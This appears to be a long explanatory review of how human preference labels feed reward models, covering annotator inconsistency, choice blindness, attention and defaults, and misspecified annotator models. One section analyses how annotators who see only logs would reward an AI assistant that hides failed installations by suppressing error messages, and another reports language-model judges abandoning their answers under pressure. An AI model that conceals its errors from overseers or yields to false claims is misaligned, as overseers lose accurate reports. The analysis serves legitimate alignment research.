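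None of the four checks establishes that the annotator understood the question as the developer did. Suppose a developer uses "helpful" to mean informative, and an annotator takes it to mean reassuring. The annotator picks the gentle reply to the frightened patient every time, whichever order the replies appear in, and picks it again when the question becomes "Does this response assist the user effectively?" The preference is stable, but the developer would be wrong to treat it as a judgement about which reply is more informative. Similarly, two annotators who disagree about the replies may share the same values and differ only in what they take "helpful" to mean.

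Finding this out requires other methods. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Another option is a statistical test for differential item functioning, which checks whether people from different groups answer a questionnaire item differently even when they are alike on the quality the questionnaire measures.

### Choosing between the same two patients

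Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran the repeat check on decisions about kidney allocation. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, based on their profiles. Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

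The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. They also discarded any session with a failed attention check. The people who remained were probably more careful than a typical annotator.

The researchers showed participants some pairs of patients more than once and measured how often each participant made their usual choice, meaning the patient they picked more often in that pair. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants did so about 99% of the time. The second study also had three pairs that divided people. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. The group split 53% to 47%, and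 the average participant made their usual choice 86% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues give 10–18% as the share of changed answers on controversial pairs, although the averages they report for individual pairs range from about 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair. These percentages make people look a little steadier than they are, because even someone who tossed a coin each time they saw a pair would, over 20 showings, make their "usual" choice about 59% of the time.

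Close calls seem to explain these changes better than carelessness does. In the pair above, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, and people were more stable when the two patients' fitted scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of that correlation may arise because the fit included the repeated choices, so wavering over a pair would tend to give the two patients similar scores.

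If participants changed their answers because the choices were close, the changes don't imply that their values changed, since someone with fixed rewards would also waver over close choices. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) separates this kind of noise from variation in the preferences themselves, as when someone gives more weight to waiting time on one day than on another.

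Boerstler and colleagues looked for the second kind by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs when the two models came from different sessions of the same person, and on 73.4% when they came from different people. Some disagreement is inevitable when each model is fitted to only one session, so the researchers also simulated participants who applied a fixed rule without error. For these simulated participants, predictions from different sessions matched on 88.6% of pairs. The researchers took the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that real participants changed how they decided from session to session.

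That conclusion seems too strong, because the simulated participants chose consistently even when options were nearly equal. A real person who makes ordinary errors would fall short of 88.6% even if their values stayed constant. A fairer baseline would have given the simulated participants similar errors. The small gap between 79.6% and 73.4% also probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which should make those models more precise.

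A developer could learn more by repeating pairs within a session and across sessions. If an annotator's priorities shift from day to day, their answers to the same pair should match more often within a session than across days, although remembering the earlier answer could have the same effect.

### Searching existing datasets for repeats

Most preference datasets contain no deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in two datasets. These were PRISM, the source of the two answers about South Africa's president, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to measure how similar two prompts were, and called a pair of similar items inconsistent if one annotator's scores for them differed by at least 15 points.

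| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity that two prompts needed (maximum 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs, pooling all annotators | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The median annotator is reported to be inconsistent on 56% of pairs, while the pooled rate is 20%. Both can be true only if some annotators supplied a great many consistent pairs. An appendix gives a different count at the same threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs inconsistent, or 55%. The median may therefore come from this larger set.

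Another problem is that the similarity threshold for repeats applies to the prompts, not to the answers people scored. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. So in most of them, the annotator scored two different answers to the same question and may have had a good reason to prefer one. If someone gave the outdated answer about South Africa's president 20 points and the correct one 90, this method could count them as inconsistent. The larger set may have the same problem, since its rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical.

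The PluriHarms rate has a similar flaw. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought the two prompts in four of these pairs deserved different ratings. For instance, they expected annotators to rate a request for a more graphic story about animal abuse as more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, the 36% counted as inconsistent includes 106 observations in which annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

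The remaining three PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the prompts in each to be equivalent. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 observations. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the two reactor prompts aren't quite the same. One mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximising power output, which a non-expert could mistake for ordinary engineering. Large differences were much rarer, at 5%, for two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs.

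Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had scored exactly the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified each case by reading it:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
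| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The proportions are weak evidence about labels in general. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so they can't estimate how often annotators lack a preference. They also used the type of content to help decide the category, so it is not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. The annotator who gave the "Hello" scores may instead have had no fixed idea of what 50 meant on the scale, or may have been scoring the conversation as a whole. Either way, the annotator might still choose the polite reply over a rude one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they were interpreting the cases and couldn't observe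 what the annotators were thinking.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency another way. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected if the same annotator's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

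This measure can penalise annotators for drawing distinctions. Consider two privacy prompts, one about how a school records grades and the other about how to stalk a classmate. An annotator who rates them 10 and 80 has a higher variance within the theme than one who rates both 80. The first annotator is also more permissive on average, but no less consistent.

That matters because the annotators with lower ratios did tend to be stricter, with ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than those of the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, but it could partly reflect a real difference in values. If so, filtering would remove a point of view along with the noise. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall mean rating by about 6.6 points. The abstract describes the shift as over 13 points, which is the gap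 between the two halves.

The 18.6% figure is difficult to check because the appendix counts reversed verdicts without giving the number of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the less consistent half reversed 11. The result shows that a small panel's verdict can depend on who is on it, but nobody has shown that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of filtering on reward models is still an open question.

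### Whether annotators notice a swapped choice

An experimenter can test whether people recognise their own answers instead of asking the same question twice. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs for the rejected ones, and asked people to explain their choices. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and often gave confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

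Wu tested whether annotators would report that their choices had been swapped. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants explicitly reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

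Not reporting a swap isn't the same as not noticing it. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, and nine described the manipulation in the questionnaire after reporting none of their swaps. A paid participant might assume that the website had a fault and carry on. The justifications are more informative. Wu used language models to classify them, with some manual checking:

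| What the justification described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21% |
| Neither in particular, as in "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

The people in the second row may have written from memory without reading the page, in which case their original preference was intact. Only the 21% clearly gave reasons for an answer they hadn't chosen. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" even though it said Lucifer was a planet.

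The experiment suggests that a developer can't validate a label just by asking the annotator to explain it, since people can produce plausible reasons for either answer. It doesn't show that the participant's choice was arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. When an experimenter calmly but falsely told them they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always objected, and the rest accepted the claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When the experimenter reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with such models will need to check the models' answers for stability too.

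### What a reward model learns from unstable labels

Wu's experiment bears on the objection that random inconsistency averages out over a large dataset. Wu randomly reversed labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 training comparisons and trained two reward models of different sizes on the altered data. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Yet with 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test labels fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

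If annotators pick A over B 90% of the time, reversing 19% of the labels at random lowers the rate to about 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the inferred reward gap is the log-odds of that rate, so it falls by half, from 2.2 to 1.1, but A still ranks above B. Non-attitudes, which are answers given without a settled preference, have a similar effect. If a third of labels were coin flips, about a sixth of all labels would be the opposite of what a settled preference would have produced.

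Halving all the rewards would do little harm, since a developer can adjust τ to compensate, but instability probably varies between topics. If annotators have firm views about spelling and unsettled ones about how to comfort a frightened patient, the reward model will learn large differences in reward for spelling and small ones for comfort, and a language model trained on it will give more weight to spelling.

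Ranking also suffers when the data are limited. Wu had each altered version of the smaller reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with the version trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and it disappeared when half were reversed, which leaves no information in the labels. Even then, the reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, so its scores didn't simply reflect the annotators' lack of preference.

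Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps damaged the reward model much more than reversing the 30% with the largest. Wu argues that people are also most likely to accept a swapped choice when the two options are close, but the evidence came from the language models, not the human participants. A computer selected all the reversals, so the experiment shows how a given amount of instability would affect a reward model, not how unstable real annotators' choices are.

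Averaging does not remove errors that many annotators share. The 91 people who rated both reactor prompts rated the second 15 points lower on average, and thousands more people might well do the same. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' reply to the objection. They also consider whether developers could use a more flexible annotator model, with a separate reliability for each person or item. Such a model could in principle represent non-attitudes by setting the reliability β to zero, which makes both answers equally likely. But someone who has thought hard and finds two answers equally good could also split their picks evenly. Their labels would look the same as those of someone with no opinion, unless the form let them choose between "equally good" and "no opinion".

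Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so hiring more careful annotators may not remove them. The kidney studies support this, since participants changed their answers even in sessions where they passed the checks, and tended to do so after thinking for longer. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that it is unclear how common these problems are in the datasets companies use, and how much they affect finished models.

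### Stable answers that annotators would not endorse

Ghafouri and colleagues call a response that passes their checks a "genuine preference". It would be safer to call it a stable answer to the question as the annotator understood it. An annotator who firmly but wrongly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, and picks "Sydney" for that reason, will pass every check, though they would reject the choice if they knew the facts.

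Labelling can itself create a stable preference. In later choice-blindness experiments, people who were shown a face they had rejected, and accepted it as their choice, tended to favour that face in subsequent choices. An annotator who repeats an earlier label may have held the preference all along, or may have formed it because they believe they chose that way before.

An annotator who wavers between a blunt and a gentle reply may have values that would settle the choice if they had more time, or may conclude on reflection that either reply is acceptable. Discarding their labels as noise would hide that they found the choice difficult, which may be worth knowing when a chatbot has to make the same choice.

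A consistency score would also count against an annotator who switched from "Sydney" to "Canberra" after reading a reliable source. A developer who uses a source to find mistaken labels can separate such corrections from ordinary wavering by showing each pair twice, with the same delay for everyone, and letting only half the annotators read the source in between.

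## Modelling what annotators notice, know and default to

An annotator who gives the same answer every time may still have overlooked something or be choosing out of habit. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for this, because it attributes the log-odds entirely to a difference in reward. Researchers have proposed annotator models that also represent attention, habits and mistaken beliefs. These models are more realistic, but developers who use them must estimate more unknowns from the same labels.

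### Attention and defaults

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing adds two quantities to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (R(A) − R(B)).

R is the value an annotator would give an answer after taking in everything relevant and applying the standard the developer intended. η is the default, a tendency to choose an option for its position, format or familiarity, regardless of its value. β, which Xing calls attention, is a non-negative number that measures how strongly the real difference in value affects the choice. It works like the reliability β in the earlier formula for noisy choice, but here both β and η can differ from pair to pair.

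Suppose an annotator compares two computer programs, one of which occasionally deletes the user's files. The safe program is worth 4 more. An annotator who tests both programs thoroughly might have a β of 1, and would pick the safe one 98% of the time. One who only skims them might have a β of 0.05, and would pick it 55% of the time. If the faulty program also has a neater layout, and the skimming annotator's default adds 1 to the log-odds of picking the neater program, the log-odds of picking the safe one fall from 0.2 to −0.8, and the annotator picks it 31% of the time.

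The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, which assumes that people gather information only while it is worth the effort. If each unit of information takes a fixed effort κ and someone uses information as well as possible, the log-odds of their choice equal a habitual tendency plus the difference in value divided by κ. β is then 1/κ, so choices follow value more closely when checking takes less effort. Xing offers this as motivation for the formula, not proof, since η also has to cover effects of position and layout that the economic theory leaves out.

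Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means two answers have the same reward. In Xing's model, it can also mean that annotators didn't notice the difference, or that a default happened to cancel its effect on their choices. Annotators might split evenly over two limericks because the poems are equally funny, and over two programs because nobody spotted the fault in one of them. A Bradley–Terry reward model would give the two programs equal scores, so training a language model on those scores would not discourage the fault.

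Buying more labels is an expensive way to deal with low attention. Suppose one answer is worth 1 more than another, there is no default, and the developer knows β. To identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels when β is 1, about 325 when it is 0.1 and about 32,400 when it is 0.01. When β is zero, no number is enough. Extra labels reveal almost nothing when the split is even because nobody noticed the difference between the answers. A developer following a common rule of thumb might well pay for them anyway, because in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model a label is most informative about the reward gap when the split is close to even.

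### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

If attention is equally low for every pair and annotators have no defaults, the Bradley–Terry scores are the true rewards multiplied by β, so the ranking is still correct. The ranking can be wrong if some differences are easier to notice than others.

Suppose three answers to a question, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C are short and have the same layout, so annotators easily see that C is worse. A is long and technical, so it is harder to compare with either of the others. Xing gives an example that fits this story, in which the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for a small positive ε. The corresponding attention multipliers are ε, ε/2 and 5ε. There are no defaults, and the majority picks the better answer in every pair.

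A developer now fits a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of labels for each pair. The best-fitting scores have to reproduce each answer's overall record against the other two. When the log-odds are small, this means that each answer's predicted log-odds must add up to the same total as its observed log-odds. If C's score is 0, A's is x and B's is y, then

(x − y) + x = ε + ε

(y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε.

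The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best answer and most annotators prefer it to B. B scores higher because it beat C by a wide margin in an easy comparison, while A won only narrowly, since its advantages are hard to see.

The same reversal happens when the log-odds are larger. If ε is 0.4, the exact scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C:

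| Pair | Annotators' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The fit also depends on which pairs the developer chose to show. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training fits the scores whose predictions are closest on average to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. In Xing's example, with small ε, the reward model would rank A first if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The developer could therefore reverse the ranking without changing the answers or how annotators judge them.

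*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes a more flexible formula, which learns the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities instead of assuming its shape. The method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the curve, and requires only that the curve never fall as the difference grows. This should help if annotators' errors follow an unusual distribution, but it can't reproduce the choices in the table because it still uses one curve for every pair. Any scores that put A above B and B above C make A's lead over C larger than B's, so the curve would have to predict at least 88% for A over C, when the actual rate is 60%.

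A developer can at least detect this problem with the cycle test described earlier. The loop from A to B to C and back to A gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero, so no set of scores reproduces the choices.

A consistent habit can still pass the test. Suppose β is 1 for every pair, but annotators default to C's familiar format, which adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing C over either alternative. The log-odds are then 1 for A over B, −2 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which add up to zero. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C fit perfectly, but they rank C first even though it is the worst answer.

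Choices can follow the Bradley–Terry model even when no annotator made them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds whenever, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. Some developers build such datasets by generating good answers with one system and bad answers with another. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of its frequency in the good source divided by its frequency in the bad one. If it makes up 3% of the good source's answers and 1% of the bad source's, its score is about 1.1. This score describes the two systems and reflects somebody's values only to the extent that the developer chose the systems well.

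### Separating reward, attention and defaults

Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate varying attention from rewards. For any rewards and attention multipliers a developer proposes, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. The required default for each pair is the observed log-odds minus β times the proposed difference in reward.

For example, the choices in the table, whose log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, could come from annotators whose true rewards run in the opposite order, with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. If β is 1 throughout, defaults of 1.4 for A over B, 2.4 for A over C and 3 for B over C reproduce the log-odds exactly. Annotators would then value C most but pick the others out of strong habit. This is a narrower case of the general result that any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner.

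A developer can infer more from the labels if annotators have no defaults. Attention can't be negative, so whichever answer wins the majority in a pair must be the better one, though an exactly even split doesn't show which is better. In Xing's example, a developer who counted majorities would get the correct order of A, B and C, but one who fitted a Bradley–Terry model would not. Counting majorities still wouldn't show the sizes of the gaps, because the choices fit rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and also rewards of 100, 1 and 0 with much lower attention for comparisons involving A.

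Developers can't easily be sure that annotators have no defaults, but they can remove the effect of defaults that depend on position. If annotators see each pair of answers, A and B, in both orders, a preference for the left-hand side raises A's log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. Suppose annotators pick A 73% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The log-odds are about 1 and 0. Their average, 0.5, is the part due to the answers themselves, and the left-hand preference adds or subtracts 0.5. This calculation assumes that attention doesn't depend on the order.

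### Evidence from chatbot votes and tilted bars

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from pairs of language models. The public dataset contains 57,477 votes on 64 models. After removing ties, he kept only pairs of models with at least 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

Xing then split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic part accounts for about 31% of the total sum of squares in the three-answer example and 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes. Chance alone produces some cycles, so he fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial datasets with the same number of votes per pair. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and under 1% of them had a share as high as the real votes did (p = 0.008).

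This is fairly good evidence that no single set of scores generated the votes, but the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after a rough allowance for noise, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts which chatbot people will vote for almost as well as any model could with these data. The result also leaves out ties, which were 31% of the votes. When ties count as half a win for each side, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the excess stops being significant if pairs with fewer votes are also included.

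Xing acknowledges that the cycles may have nothing to do with attention. The votes combine many people and many prompts. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, the pooled votes could contain cycles even if everybody checked both answers carefully. No individual cycle stood out, so there is no particular group of models to examine for a cause. The study also covers only the pairs that the website showed.

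Xing's other case study used an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how many levels, up to a maximum of three. They also recorded how long participants took and where they looked.

The participants' choices followed the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but its steepness varied sixfold between people. With a difference of one level, the log-odds of a correct choice were about 0.45 (a 61% success rate) for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 (94%) for the most sensitive. These slopes measure β directly, but differences in eyesight or effort could explain them as well as differences in attention could.

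Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 71%. A default would produce this pattern, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Response times contained some information that the choices didn't. People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better. Its response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is still very little for one trial.

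Xing argues that response times could help distinguish a real tie from a large difference that annotators failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't test this, because the difference was always in the angle that participants were looking for. An annotator who fails to notice a false claim in a fluent answer might decide quickly and confidently, so the response time would suggest a clear preference for the wrong answer.

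### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Even a perfectly attentive annotator can misjudge what isn't on the screen. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. In the model, the annotator forms a belief about what probably happened, works out the expected reward under that belief, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

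In one example, an AI assistant has to install some drivers and then CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. The annotator sees only a log. The normal installation command logs both success and failure. The assistant can also use a version of the command that discards error messages, so a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

Suppose that, relative to stopping after the drivers, a visible failure has a value of −5 and a hidden failure has a value of −6, because nobody can fix it straight away. Suppose also that an annotator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant has hidden a failure. The annotator values that log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which is much better than −5. If β is 1, they choose the hidden failure over the visible one about 98% of the time. If they had seen everything, they would have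 chosen the visible failure 73% of the time.

A reward model fitted to such labels learns the value of what the annotator sees, so training favours an assistant that hides its errors. This continues until the annotator is about 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, at which point silence looks as bad as a visible failure. If the annotator is 90% sure, an assistant that sensibly stopped after the drivers looks worse than one that tried the installation and visibly failed. Training then favours attempting the installation even when it is so unlikely to succeed that stopping would be better.

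The cycle test can't detect any of this, because the annotator chooses sensibly given what they know, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with each log's expected value as its reward.

The same reasoning applies when an annotator can see both answers but doesn't know the facts. The annotator who picks "Sydney" and similar confident errors 70% of the time has log-odds of about 0.85 for choosing them. An annotator would choose this way if they valued a correct answer 2 points above a wrong one and thought the confident answer had a 71% chance of being correct. The reward model would then score the wrong answer 0.85 above the right one, even though the annotator valued the right answer 2 points more.

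A developer who knew the annotator's beliefs could sometimes calculate the true rewards from the labels. Lang and colleagues give another example in which an assistant may install NumPy, a Python library. The usual command reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as not trying. Suppose the labels imply that this log is worth 3, an annotator who sees it thinks there is a 50% chance that the installation succeeded, and other comparisons show that not trying is worth 0. Half the value of success must then equal 3, so success is worth 6.

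Other cases remain ambiguous even when the developer knows the annotator's beliefs perfectly. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Suppose an annotator who sees that message thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant used the hiding command. If the value of the message inferred from the labels is 6, success could be worth 6 with either command, or 5 with the normal command and 15 with the hiding one, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 is also 6. The annotator would choose the same logs in either case. But an assistant trained on the values 5 and 15 would use the hiding command unless the installation almost always failed.

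Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from the usual added constant, the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly the changes to the reward that average to zero for everything the annotator could see. More labels from the same logs can't reduce this ambiguity, but showing annotators which command the assistant used would resolve it in this case.

Their examples are mathematical, and they did not test how real annotators form beliefs about what they can't see. They describe how to specify those beliefs as an open question. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred reward, but the multiplier can be large. In the NumPy example, a developer who assumes the annotator's belief is 49% when it is 50% infers that success is worth 6.1 instead of 6. If the developer assumes 4% when the belief is 5%, the inferred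 value is 7.5.

### How much a slightly wrong annotator model matters

Even models that account for attention, defaults and beliefs simplify how people choose, so the rewards inferred with these models may be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew its opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, they may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

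They also simulated a program observing Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a program that assumes she is rational apart from random errors becomes very confident that she cares less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finishes, it attributes her behaviour to a high error rate and returns roughly to its initial estimate of how much she cares about finishing. A program that allows for people giving extra weight to immediate costs never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

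A model can predict someone's actions more accurately while describing their values less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal but makes two small errors about when the person will work predicts 98%, so a developer who chose by predictive accuracy would pick the wrong explanation.

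Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this, and that a program that understood the goal would also predict how the person went about the task. They find this reasonable but point to a case where similar reasoning failed. Linguists had good grounds for thinking sentences have a tree-like structure, yet language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than models built on trees.

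Skalse and Abate analyse the question mathematically for people who act over many steps. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all possible policies in the same order, to 1, where the rewards are opposites. An annotator model is robust to small errors if a small change in behaviour can never lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They prove that a model is robust in this sense only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different behaviour. They also prove that continuous annotator models, which include all the standard models of noisy choice, never meet this condition.

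Small mistakes about a person's circumstances can be just as serious. In the earlier example, a person's button is equally likely to open the left or right door. If pressing it is worth 5 to them on average, they might value each door at 5, or the left at 1,000 and the right at −990. A developer who believes the odds are even regards these as equally good explanations. But if the button actually opens the left door 51% of the time, pressing it is worth 5 in the first case and 24.9 in the second, so at most one explanation can be right. Because the doors' values can be arbitrarily extreme, even a tiny error in the odds can cause a large error in the value of pressing the button.

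Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount rate. In their summary of earlier work for AIhub, they called this somewhat surprising because researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily.

These theorems are about guarantees, and they allow rewards as strange as 1,000 for one door and −990 for the other. Skalse and Abate note that a developer might avoid some of the problems by ruling out such rewards in advance, provided the true reward isn't among them. The results on discounting and doors also have little relevance to an annotator who compares two finished answers, because nothing happens after the choice.

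Some errors are harmless even in their framework. A developer who misjudges the overall level of noise, by any amount, still ranks policies correctly, because the error only scales all the rewards by the same factor. But misjudging how noise varies between pairs can make the ranking wrong, as Xing's example shows.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that a tiny error in the annotator model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward when people choose from a continuous range of actions. But their proof requires a very odd person, whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions the developer happened to record. For example, if the developer recorded a driver turning the wheel by 12.31 degrees, that driver would have to be unusually likely to turn it by 12.31 degrees,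 but not by 12.30 or 12.32.

Hong and colleagues' main result excludes such people. It assumes that the probabilities of a person's choices respond to the reward in a smooth and regular way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla can't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more valuable to them. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) · D,

where D measures how far the annotator model's predictions are from the person's real choice probabilities, and c is how sharply the choice probabilities single out the true reward. If a developer improves the annotator model and D falls, so does the limit on the error.

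They also tested this in simulated grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Small departures from the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward, both for artificial biases and for one derived from real people's play. However, these tests used demonstrations of a task rather than comparisons between answers.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the smoothness assumption mostly unexamined and take for granted that only one reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues admit that the assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, though they found that many natural biases satisfy it.

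The two groups also measure error differently. Suppose annotators would choose A over B 49.5% of the time, but a small bias raises the rate to 50.5%. A developer then infers that A is worth 0.02 more than B, when it is actually worth 0.02 less. Hong and colleagues would count this as a very small error, because the inferred difference is off by only 0.04. On Skalse and Abate's scale it is the largest possible error, because the ranking is backwards.

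Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible here if annotators pay full attention, because A and B are then worth almost the same and choosing the wrong one loses little. Their guarantee is much weaker when attention is low. For a single comparison in Xing's model, c can be no larger than β²/4. If the annotator model predicts a choice 60% of the time and the true rate is 65%, the guarantee can at best limit the typical error in the reward to about 0.2 when β is 1, and to about 2 when β is 0.1.

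Low attention also makes a reversed ranking more harmful. If β is 0.005, a choice rate of 50.5% corresponds to a true difference of 4, which is the difference between the safe program and the one that deletes files. A bias that moved the rate to 49.5% would lead the developer to prefer the program that deletes files.

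## Pooling annotators who value different things

The annotator models described so far let people differ in attention, habits and knowledge, but use a single reward function for everyone's values. Most preference datasets combine labels from many people, and developers usually fit one reward model to all the labels without recording who made each choice. If those people value different things, the fitted scores may not match any individual's values or the group's average.

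### A majority of 57%

Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A 3 units more than answer B, and the other 40% value B 6 units more than A. They all follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a member of the majority picks A 95.3% of the time and a member of the minority picks it 0.2% of the time. The share of pooled labels that favour A is

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 0.57.

The log-odds are about 0.29, so a reward model fitted to these labels scores A 0.29 above B. But the average difference in value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, which favours B.

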